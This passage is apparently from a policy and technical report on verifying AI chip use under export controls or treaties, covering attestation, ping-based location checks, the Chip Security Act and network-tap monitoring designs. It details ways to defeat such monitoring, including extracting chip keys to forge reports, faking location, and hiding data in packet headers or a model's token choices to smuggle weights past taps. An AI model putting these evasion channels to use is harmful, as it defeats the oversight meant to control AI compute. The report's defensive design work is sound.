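*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every training step in a signed chain. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the model's weights before and after the step, and the system repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the results match. If it repeats 1% of the steps and a cheat has falsified 500 of them, the chance that it misses them all is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. This simplified calculation ignores attempts to fool the fingerprint. The fingerprint is designed so that changing only a few weights almost always alters it. To keep it the same, a cheat would have to change many weights at once, which makes the change easier to catch when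 the system repeats the step.

Liu and Sharma developed their system so that researchers could trust one another's published results. Using it to train a model with 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long as usual, and it also worked across several machines. In the fast version, the program that signs the records runs on the trainer's own computer, and its code is scrambled to make it hard to copy or alter. That may be enough to stop a researcher from exaggerating results, but an intelligence agency could spend years unscrambling the code.

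*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) instead uses a CPU with confidential computing to recompute some of the steps an older GPU has performed. The method is meant for training that limits what a model can reveal about any individual in its data. The estimated probability of a false alarm against an honest trainer was far below the target of one in a thousand, but this estimate comes from a single run. The experiments used small language models. CPUs are much slower than GPUs at this arithmetic, so repeating even one training step of a leading model could take a very long time.

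Both methods check the runs that an owner declares. If the owner trains another model without starting the recording software, there are no records to check.

### Trusted hardware in a rival's hands

The main objection to all these uses of confidential computing is that they assume a trustworthy manufacturer and an opponent who won't take the hardware apart, and rival states can't safely assume either.

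Suppose the United States is checking H100s in China. The Chinese government could take one to a laboratory and try to extract its private key. If it succeeded without destroying the chip, another computer could use the key to send reassuring reports while the real H100 ran something else. The government might not even have to attack the GPU, because in the prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues, the CPU signs the final statement about training. Anyone with the CPU's key could combine a genuine GPU report with false hashes.

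Now suppose China is checking H100s in the United States. Nvidia made the chips, installed the keys, issued the certificates and wrote the reference values. The US government could order Nvidia to certify keys for GPUs that exist only in software, and these would pass every check.

Commercial hardware isn't built to rule out such attacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, including swapping GPUs and attaching devices to the memory, from their security claims. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies, according to Baker and colleagues. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers with physical access to servers defeated the protections of several widely used trusted-hardware systems. Vendors usually can't repair a flaw in the die, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s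 at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the hardware needs only to reveal tampering, not to prevent it, and compares this standard to the IAEA's approach to nuclear material. Each GPU has its own key, so a state that wanted to free 10,000 GPUs for secret work by extracting keys would have to attack 10,000 chips. If 1% of the GPUs in a large cluster showed signs of tampering and inspectors examined 300 at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This approach works well against attacks that damage the chip or its casing. It doesn't work if the attacker can remove the equipment used in the attack without leaving a trace, or finds a flaw that lets software extract the keys.

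Inspections help less against a dishonest manufacturer. Inspectors could record the public key of every GPU they see and later accept only reports signed with the matching private keys. This would stop Nvidia from inventing additional GPUs, but it could still forge reports from the real ones if it had kept copies of their private keys. Inspectors could also scan a sample of chips and compare them with the design files, if Nvidia agreed to share those files, which are valuable trade secrets. Baker and colleagues say that reliable methods for this comparison still need research.

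Baker and colleagues treat security features on the chip as one of six layers of verification, alongside others such as network taps, power sensors and whistleblowers, so nobody has to trust the chips alone. They consider it possible that existing chips are secure enough, but expect that without a major effort most would have unfixable flaws. On that view, attestation is worth having because it is cheap and complicates cheating, but an agreement between rivals shouldn't depend on it.

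The layers can also interfere with one another. When Blackwell GPUs encrypt their traffic, the verifier can't read what a network tap records unless the prover shares the key. A verifier that doesn't trust Nvidia's attestation may prefer that the prover leave confidential mode off so that other equipment can monitor what the GPUs send.

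## Checking the location of chips already in use

Nvidia has begun checking where some customers keep their chips, because of export controls. The US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by buying chips in other countries and moving them to China. Of the properties an agreement might verify, location is the only one for which a company is now, at the government's urging and on any real scale, adding checks to chips already sold.

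A GPU's attestation report contains no location. But a verifier can work out roughly where the chip is from how quickly it answers.

### Measuring distance by delay

Ping-based location uses a landmark server, a trusted machine in a place the verifier knows. The check has three steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
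3. The server stops timing when the signature arrives, then checks that it came from the right chip.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the whole exchange takes one millisecond, the signal travelled at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is within about 100 km of the server. If it takes ten milliseconds, the limit is 1,000 km.

Delays can only make this radius larger. Suppose a chip is 30 km away by a 45 km cable route. The signal needs 0.45 milliseconds for the round trip. If network equipment adds 0.15 milliseconds and the chip takes 0.4 milliseconds to sign, the total is one millisecond, and the verifier gets a radius of 100 km. The owner can add delay to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make light travel faster. A quick answer is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one proves very little. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds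 to answer could be 4,000 km away or in the next room behind a congested router.

An owner determined to cheat can still make a chip seem a little closer than it is. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with a private radio link could be up to 150 km away and still answer within a millisecond. Subtracting the chip's signing time is also risky. If the verifier subtracts 0.4 milliseconds but the owner finds a way to get the signature in 0.1 milliseconds, the chip can be 30 km farther away than it seems.

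Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be. A circle with a radius of 100 km around Singapore includes all of Singapore, part of Malaysia and some Indonesian islands. Suppose a second server in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from the first, receives the chip's reply in 2.5 milliseconds. The chip must then also be within 250 km of Kuala Lumpur, which leaves only part of southern Malaysia.

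### How accurate the method is

Published estimates of the accuracy of location checks differ. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which takes the figure from another news report. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, gives about 50 miles (80 km).

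The two figures are compatible, since CSET's is a best case. A radius of 20 miles requires a signal round trip of about a third of a millisecond, and a radius of 50 miles requires one of 0.8 milliseconds. Both require a landmark server close to the chip. In a country with no server nearby, the radius could be hundreds of kilometres.

A rough location is often good enough for export control. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip smuggled there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore by fibre. A chip that answers in five milliseconds therefore can't be in Shenzhen.

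An agreement on AI development would often need more precision than a 20-mile radius, which covers about 3,200 square kilometres, more than four times the area of Singapore. CSET notes that the method can't reliably tell nearby data centers apart. If a state moved 10,000 chips from a declared data center to a secret one across the city, every chip could still pass the location check.

An owner can't fake a quick answer by putting an ordinary computer next to the landmark server to relay messages, because the random number still has to travel to the distant chip and the signature has to travel back. But if the owner has extracted the chip's private key, the nearby computer can sign for the chip, wherever the chip really is. Voltgrid News reports a similar warning that opponents with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location.

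CAIS Action Fund says that the method needs only a software update and that working prototypes exist on H100s. If so, location checks could be added to several million Hopper chips, as long as the chips have a network connection and their owners install the software.

### Fleet Intelligence, from optional to compulsory

Nvidia's own location tool started as a product for data-center managers. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that would show customers the temperature, power use and errors of all their GPUs on one dashboard, grouped by site. The software could read data but not change how a GPU worked, and Nvidia promised to publish the source code of the part that runs on customers' servers. Nvidia's announcement did not mention smuggling, but Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) presented the software as a tool against it.

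By May 2026 the service was available as Fleet Intelligence. A blog post that month advertised it for viewing and maintaining GPUs and for verifying their integrity with cryptography, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the service estimates location from data about the server and communication delays.

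Nvidia then began pressing customers to use Fleet Intelligence. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, uses the tool's records in its audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips are there.

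The tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The share is smaller now because Nvidia has sold more chips since. Even if all 100,000 were Blackwell chips, they would amount to 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of the estimated world stock in September 2026.

The new requirement will raise this number, but nobody outside Nvidia can tell by how much. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not say when the rule starts, which chip models it covers or what happens to a neocloud that refuses. Without a list of models, it is unclear whether a neocloud must enrol the H100s it bought in 2023 or only chips it buys from now on. The rule also leaves out American companies, which own most of the world's AI computing power.

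Older chips have a technical problem too, because Fleet Intelligence doesn't support attestation on Hopper GPUs. The evidence from those chips comes from software on the owner's server, which a smuggler would be able to alter and have reason to. The H100 prototypes suggest that Nvidia could fix this, at least on servers that can run confidential computing.

### Renting a chip from abroad

A company in Beijing can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet without breaking any rule about where the chips are. Location checks don't detect this because the chips stay in Malaysia.

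In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued rules on this kind of remote access. Its Bureau of Industry and Security wants to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions. According to Martin, the rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Nvidia says it will apply the rules worldwide and wants Congress to give them a firmer legal basis.

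An export licence requirement gives the government no direct control over chips already in those countries, but it does provide influence over the chips' owners, because most of them want to buy more. Martin interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American computer company with a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new rules would slow down business with honest customers, but was happy to promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped them get approval for GPUs.

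An agreement that limited how much computing each country could use for AI training would have the same problem with remote use. A ping can't show who is renting the chips, so the verifier would need other evidence, which the provider's customer records might supply.

### What the Chip Security Act would do to old chips

The Chip Security Act could make location checks a legal requirement. The original text, the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required every advanced chip to have location verification before leaving the United States or changing hands abroad, starting within 180 days. The most recent public version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dates from June 28, 2026. Huizenga drafted it as an addition to the House version of the annual defence bill.

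The June text gives the Commerce Department a choice of "chip security mechanisms":

- regular inspections or stock counts at the buyer's site
- regular statements from an American or other trusted company that all its chips are accounted for (the bill calls these "attestations", but the company makes them, not the chip)
- ping-based location with a landmark server
- anything else that shows with significant confidence that the chip hasn't gone to a forbidden destination.

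Commerce can vary the required mechanism by region and company. It cannot use the Act to require a kill switch, or to require a location mechanism that needs physical hardware changes. If Commerce requires ping-based location on new exports, it must therefore accept a version that runs as software or firmware on today's chips. The same code would probably run on chips of the same model that Nvidia sold earlier.

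The Act's security requirement applies to a covered chip already in use only if someone exports it, re-exports it (ships it from one foreign country to another) or transfers it within a foreign country. For example, an H100 that a Malaysian company bought in 2024 would need a security mechanism if the company shipped it to Indonesia or sold it to another Malaysian company, but not if it stayed in the same server with the same owner.

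A broader clause lets Commerce verify the owner and location of any chip that "has been exported" and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. Nothing in the clause limits this to future exports, so Commerce could apparently use it to look for the H100 that never moved, though the clause doesn't require it to. CAIS Action Fund says location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report, which is hard to reconcile with a government record of every exported chip.

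The Act has no effect on chips in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. It also excludes chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centers. But the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) found that the bill would impose duties on firms that make, sell or transfer advanced AI chips without needing an export license.

The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law:

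| Deadline | What Commerce does | If the Act became law on December 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to require | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Proposes regulations | September 2027 |
| One year | Issues the final rule and starts requiring mechanisms | December 2027 |
| Two years | Reviews possible improvements, then repeats the review annually for three years | December 2028 |
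| Two years after a review | May require the improvements | December 2030, after the first review |

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the original bill with the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 and finds that most of the deadlines roughly doubled. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment out before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to guard against this.

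The bill became weaker in at least one other way between March and June. The March version required the final rule to include a duty to tell the government when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Under the June version, the rule "may include" such a duty. After notifying Congress, Commerce may also waive any requirement it considers an undue burden on American competitiveness.

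At the growth rate Josh You measured, chip designers would sell about 83 million H100-equivalents in 2027, more than the 53 million in existence at the start of that year. Most would stay in the United States, where the Act would not apply. Until the final rule took effect, exporters could ship the rest without a mechanism, leaving those chips in the same position as the H100 in Malaysia.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its prospects were good. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the Senate was set to include the Act and two others on chip exports in its defence bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for all three, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales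 to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott's approval as the last one needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Negotiators could still change the wording, and whether the clause on records uses "may" or "shall" matters a great deal for old chips.

### Whether the mandate is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, Nvidia's representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this."

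Foster has an interest in the bill looking practical, and Nvidia never put the remark in writing. The company didn't respond when MIT Technology Review, which did the interview, asked it to confirm the account. But CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and the announcement of November 30 fits Foster's account better than the association's, because Nvidia would be unlikely to require its customers to use a tool that didn't work at all.

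The association has a better case on scale. Trade groups wanted the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before the law required it, and 100,000 GPUs isn't a global scale. CAIS Action Fund calls this argument circular because the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as evidence against it. A gradual rollout would address both objections, and the bill allows one because Commerce can choose different mechanisms for different regions.

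"Infeasible" can apply only to some of the options. Inspectors have counted equipment in buildings for decades, and the June text allows inspections as a mechanism. Inspections are also the obvious choice for data centers that keep their chips off the internet, because those chips can't receive a ping.

Ping-based location is much less certain to work against a government trying to defeat it. Neither Foster's conversations nor the 100,000 enrolled GPUs provide evidence about that, since the GPUs' owners chose to use the tool.

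Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. Someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect. This would be closer to Petrie's licensing scheme than to a location check.

### From export control to an agreement between rivals

Nvidia can make a neocloud in Malaysia install tracking software because the neocloud wants to buy more chips. Nvidia can use the same leverage to track chips it has already sold, since it could refuse to sell more to a customer whose existing chips stop reporting their location.

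Threatening to withhold new chips works much less well on China. One of the other bills in the defence package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from the country and has stopped selling the H200 there, according to Faisal. If US companies aren't selling chips to China, they can't threaten to stop. Chinese companies will also buy more chips from Huawei, over which the US government has no such influence.

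An agreement would therefore need China's consent, and the American approach has made that consent harder to get. The Chinese embassy condemned the three bills in July and, as Chow reports, accused the United States of "weaponising" trade and technology. A year earlier, Chinese regulators had cited proposals for tracking chips when they summoned Nvidia over the H20. China would also have little reason to accept location checks under rules that exempt every chip in the United States, so an agreement between equals would have to require American data centers to answer pings too.

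The method would suit such an agreement fairly well. The verifier doesn't have to trust the owner's network, because tampering with the network can delay a message but can't speed it up. Each side could run landmark servers in the other's territory, perhaps in its embassy and consulates, and check for itself that nobody had moved them. Some of the records would be useful too. Rehman argues that Commerce should have to keep its list of exported chips because the list could help verify a treaty later.

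The chips' keys would be harder to agree on, because a Chinese regulator can't rely on Nvidia to install and certify them the way an American export regulator can. Even if inspectors recorded every chip's public key, China would still have to trust that Nvidia had kept no copies of the private keys.

The two sides would also need a rule for chips that stop responding to location checks. Some will have failed or lost their connection, and a few may be on their way to a secret site. An exporter can hold back the next shipment until the customer explains. Under an agreement, the government being inspected would have to consent in advance to let the verifier send inspectors to the building at short notice.

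## Monitoring equipment installed around existing chips

Firmware rules, attestation and location checks all need the chip to do something, such as count its own cycles or sign a message. Monitoring equipment leaves the chip as it is and records what goes in and out. Inspectors could then treat an A100 from 2020, a Google TPU and a Huawei chip in much the same way, regardless of who made the chip's keys. Monitoring is the best reply to the claim that old chips can't be made verifiable. But it needs more cooperation from the owner than a firmware update does, because outsiders have to install and watch over equipment in the owner's building.

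*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes such a system from end to end. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the design as a working draft so that experts could find its mistakes. The design assumes that the prover's government and companies may all be working together to hide a forbidden job, and that the verifier may be trying to steal the prover's models.

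### Copying the traffic and handing over hashes

An AI cluster usually has two networks. The frontend network connects the servers to the outside world, carrying users' requests in and answers out. The backend network carries data between chips working on the same job, at much higher speeds. Cankaya would put network taps on the frontend. The chips could still exchange data freely among themselves, but everything entering or leaving the group would have to pass a tap.

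Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question:

1. The question reaches the servers over a tapped cable. The answer leaves over the same cable, along with file transfers, other users' answers and everything else.
2. The tap copies the traffic, divides it into chunks and computes a hash of each one. It doesn't work out which chunks belong to the question.
3. The tap signs the hashes and sends them to the verifier. The prover gets an exact copy of what the tap sends.
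4. The prover stores the traffic itself, and recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
5. The prover writes a manifest, which is a list of the jobs it says it ran and the hashes that belong to each.

The hashes commit the prover to its answers without revealing them to the verifier. The prover can't later present a different answer that has the same hash, and it has to commit before it knows which records the verifier will check.

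Very short messages are an exception, because the verifier could guess them. If each hash covered a single token, a computer could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possibilities almost instantly. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya and four colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or computing each hash over about 100 network messages.

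### Re-running a random sample

Days or years later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the prover to account for them. The traffic doesn't leave the building. The prover loads it into a closed group of computers with no connection to any other network, and these computers do the following:

1. They hash the traffic and check that the results match the hashes the verifier has chosen.
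2. They reassemble the question and the answer and compare them with the manifest.
3. They run the declared model on the question again and check that it gives the same answer.
4. They check the job against the agreement, for example whether the model is on a list of approved ones.
5. They release an answer in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand. If everything is in order, this could be just the list of hashes that the verifier asked about.

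If the prover can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed the challenge. A re-run that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because honest runs of the same computation can differ slightly. AI chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 makes 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

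To repeat a computation exactly, the closed computers therefore need a record of how the original chips divided up the work. Cankaya proposes that the prover log the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it split the model across chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has reproduced in software the rounding of a model with 4 billion weights, but the program was a proof of concept and wasn't built for speed.

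To check a training run, the verifier would rerun randomly chosen segments between saved snapshots. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest prover might submit "training" code that only loads finished weights hidden in the data. Possible defences include making the prover start from random weights it didn't choose, shuffling the training data in an order it didn't choose, and testing whether each snapshot has memorised the most recent training data. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences. Shuffling also doesn't work when the model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning.

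### How many records the verifier has to check

If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if one record in 1,000 is false, the chance of finding no false records in 3,000 checks is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching the prover.

| Records checked | 1 in 100 is false | 1 in 1,000 is false | 1 in 1,000,000 is false |
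|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% | 1% |

The total number of records hardly affects how many checks are needed. A cluster that answers 17 billion requests a day needs no more checks than one that answers 17 million, as long as the same share of records is false. A verifier could also spread 3,000 checks over 30 days by doing 100 a day.

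Random checks are bad at finding a violation that involves very few records. If one record in a million is false, the verifier needs about 3 million checks for a 95% chance of finding one. This calculation assumes that a check never misses a false record. If a check detects only half of them, 3,000 checks have a 78% chance, instead of 95%, of catching a prover who falsifies one record in 1,000. A job that left no record can't turn up in a sample, so the taps have to cover every cable.

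Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the closed computers. They prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the private data used in it. One research system needed 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce almost 11,000 proofs a day. Cankaya calculates that if all of them were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. Those 100 GPUs would be 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000. But current proofs work with whole numbers, and nobody had combined them with exact rounding when Cankaya wrote the draft.

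### Why the two sides don't need a chip they both trust

The tap handles the prover's secrets, but the verifier must be able to rely on it. Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to one possible solution, a chip that both governments would trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Manufacturers can also hide a flaw in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, which adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

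In Cankaya's system, each side uses its own chips to check the other's. If the verifier supplies the tap, the prover worries that the tap will send out more than hashes. A splitter in the outgoing fibre therefore gives the prover an identical copy of the signal, and the prover can recompute the hashes and compare them with that copy.

The tap could still hide a message in the exact timing or colour of the light. To prevent this, the prover's own device receives the hashes and sends them on with a new laser and new timing. That device could change the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the tap, which lets the verifier check for changes.

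The only parts that both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, such as the splitters. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope, or replace it with a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

The closed computers follow the same principle. The prover, the verifier and a third party each supply a small cluster, and the three clusters use different hardware and software. All three get the same data, and nothing leaves unless their answers match. The whole installation might fit into three server racks.

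A computer fast enough to re-run an AI model is too complicated to secure fully, so each party uses a very simple device to control a fast computer. The simple device passes on the question but withholds the answer the prover claims to have got. A sabotaged fast computer can't copy that answer, so it can match it only by doing the computation.

The verifier can learn one bit of information if its cluster gives a wrong answer on purpose, because the disagreement prevents any result from coming out. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree on how many such faults they will tolerate before they investigate.

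The draft sets a cost limit of 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally 1%. These figures are targets rather than estimates. For 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, 10% would be $300 million and 1% would be $30 million.

### A gateway for all the traffic of a cluster

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, from April 2026, gives a more detailed design for the tap. The design places a gateway on every link between the cluster and the outside world. The gateway computes the hashes and removes hidden messages that hashes of the content would not reveal.

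Every network message has a header with some values that the sender can choose freely. When a data center opens a connection, for example, it picks a port number from about 28,000 possibilities, and that choice can carry almost 15 bits of hidden data. At 1,000 connections per second, a dishonest operator could smuggle out almost 15,000 bits per second without changing the content of any message.

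The gateway overwrites these values with random numbers. If one side supplied the numbers, it could hide messages in them, so the two sides produce them together. Each side picks a string of bits and commits to it before seeing the other's. The gateway then compares the strings and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the prover picked 1011 and the verifier picked 0110, the result is 1101, which neither could have planned. The gateway also holds messages back for about 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals little.

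The paper estimates the load for 100,000 Hopper GPUs that all answer users' questions at full speed. Each GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second, and each token is sent with about 200 bytes of overhead. The total, 40 gigabytes per second, would fill a little over three ordinary 100-gigabit links. A mid-range programmable chip that costs about $4,000 could compute the hashes using 13% of its circuits.

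The prover would have to store 1,260 petabytes of traffic per year, which would take 45,000 large hard drives and cost about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data center, but it would use most of Cankaya's 1% target. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. Compressing the data and putting several tokens into each message could reduce the storage many times over.

The team has so far only simulated the gateway, in Python. The simulation runs at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for the cluster in the example. Others have built some of the parts. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to clean up headers at 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. The team expects that a small group of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

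### Hidden messages and hidden jobs

The main remaining leak is through the AI's answers. A model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, and a dishonest prover can encode a message in the choice between them. If re-runs tolerate small differences, about 0.1 bits per token can get through. For 200,000 GPUs at full speed, this adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact re-runs would stop most of this leak. Faked breakdowns could carry far less, only about 1,200 bits a day, based on about 96 failures a day and up to 13 bits in the timing of each.

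Taps on the frontend make it hard to get the result of a secret job out of the cluster, but they don't stop the job from running. They work fairly well when the forbidden job is answering questions for outside users, since every answer has to pass a tap. They work less well for training, which can go on for weeks inside the cluster with little outside traffic.

Taps on the backend network would help, but they are much harder to build. Baker and colleagues write that tapping every connection of a single chip would mean modifying proprietary links that carry terabytes per second. Links between servers are easier to tap because they carry around 100 gigabytes per second. Even so, one link would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so the taps would have to record random samples.

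Another option is to check memory. The verifier fills the memory of a group of chips with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the chips can return every piece quickly, they have no room for anything else, and any secretly trained model has been overwritten. Cankaya estimates that this would interrupt work for tens of minutes if only the fast memory is checked, and for hours if the servers' own drives are included.

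The amount of equipment an agreement needs depends on how many chips each set monitors. Cankaya thinks groups of a few hundred chips would be enough for clusters used for inference, while a training run might need a monitoring boundary around the entire cluster. Monitoring the roughly 10 million AI chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 would require 1.25 million sets of equipment at one per eight-chip server, but only about 39,000 at one per 256 chips.

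### Enclosures, added processors and new network cards

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put the monitoring equipment much closer to the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe two main parts. A guarantee processor, which is a small computer with a published design, checks what the AI chip does. A secure enclosure protects the processor and the chip from tampering. Building these parts into new chips would give the best security, but technicians could also add versions of them to existing servers.

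An enclosure around the chips can show whether anyone has opened it, but not what the chips compute. Simpler enclosures rely on seals and cameras, much like those that nuclear inspectors use. More ambitious ones have sensors in their walls and destroy the chips with a surge of electricity if someone breaks in. Petrie and Aarne think a simple version for data centers could be ready in one to three years, after two to ten person-years of work. Only four products on the market have the highest US government rating for resisting physical attack, and they protect small cryptographic devices that produce far less heat than an AI chip. Even today's best enclosures would probably not keep out a determined state.

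Technicians can't open a sealed enclosure to make repairs without raising suspicion. At the failure rate Meta reported for a cluster of H100s, an enclosure with eight GPUs would have a hardware failure about every 260 days, and one with 72 GPUs about every 29 days. A large enclosure would need spare chips, or inspectors to watch each repair.

An added guarantee processor could plug into a free expansion slot in the server and read the GPU's memory directly, which Nvidia's hardware allows. This could show which model the chip was running. However, the data would pass through several other components, and a skilled owner might be able to fake it. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing also blocked this kind of access. They estimate that designing a trustworthy processor would take 10 to 40 person-years.

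Petrie and Aarne favour retrofitting a new network card. Each accelerator reaches the rest of the cluster through such a card, so a monitor on the card is harder to bypass than one in a side slot. The card could encrypt traffic and block connections to chips outside an approved group.

It could also keep track of how much computing went into a model. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each card kept only a running total, A's card would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, counting A's operations twice. The cards instead exchange a list with a separate entry for each chip, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list takes up only about 30 megabytes.

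Amazon already puts its own network cards into Nvidia's racks, so replacing the standard cards is possible. But large cloud companies have built their own systems for managing and encrypting network traffic, and changing these would be expensive. The card also misses traffic on the fast NVLink connections inside a server. Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing the enclosure, the card and the checking software would cost $10 million to $100 million, about the price of 330 to 3,300 H100s.

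### Slower networks and power sensors

To enforce the bandwidth limits that Scher and Thiergart proposed, the parties could install slow switches between groups of chips and remove the fast cables, instead of relying on the chips' firmware. In the gateway example, a group of 128 GPUs would need only about 51 megabytes per second for its answers, while a single modern network card can carry 100 gigabytes per second. Slow switches already exist, so this is probably one of the quickest options to install. It has the same weakness as limits in firmware, which is that new training methods need less and less communication between groups.

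Power sensors show how hard the chips are working. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the measurements with the declared jobs and looking for jobs that run suspiciously slowly, chips that draw more power than their jobs need, or patterns of power use that don't match the jobs. Electricity use is hard to fake without altering the hardware, and Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype that measures it in fine detail.

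The measurements are imprecise, though. If the verifier can predict the power use of 100,000 chips only to within 5%, the owner could hide the work of about 5,000 of them. The owner might also fill declared jobs with useless instructions to explain the extra power. Baker and colleagues therefore think that such methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing. The amount that can be tolerated will shrink as AI developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

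| Method | What it can show | What technicians install | Time needed | State of development in the sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend taps and re-runs | Which jobs produced the traffic that left the cluster | Taps or gateways, storage, closed computers | A few months for a small demonstration | Gateway simulated, some parts in commercial use |
| Secure enclosure | Whether anyone has tampered with the hardware | Seals, cameras, possibly sensors | 1–3 years | Products exist for small devices |
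| Added processor | What is in the chip's memory | A device in a free slot | 10–40 person-years for the design | Early prototype that measures power |
| New network card | Which chips work together, and how much they compute | A card for each accelerator or server | Similar design work, then integration | Design only |
| Bandwidth limits | That separate groups can't exchange data quickly | Slow switches, fewer cables | Probably short | Equipment exists, but the limits are untested as a treaty rule |
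| Power sensors | Roughly how much computing took place | Meters for each chip, server or rack | Short for coarse checks | Meters exist, but precise estimates need research |

### What the owner has to allow

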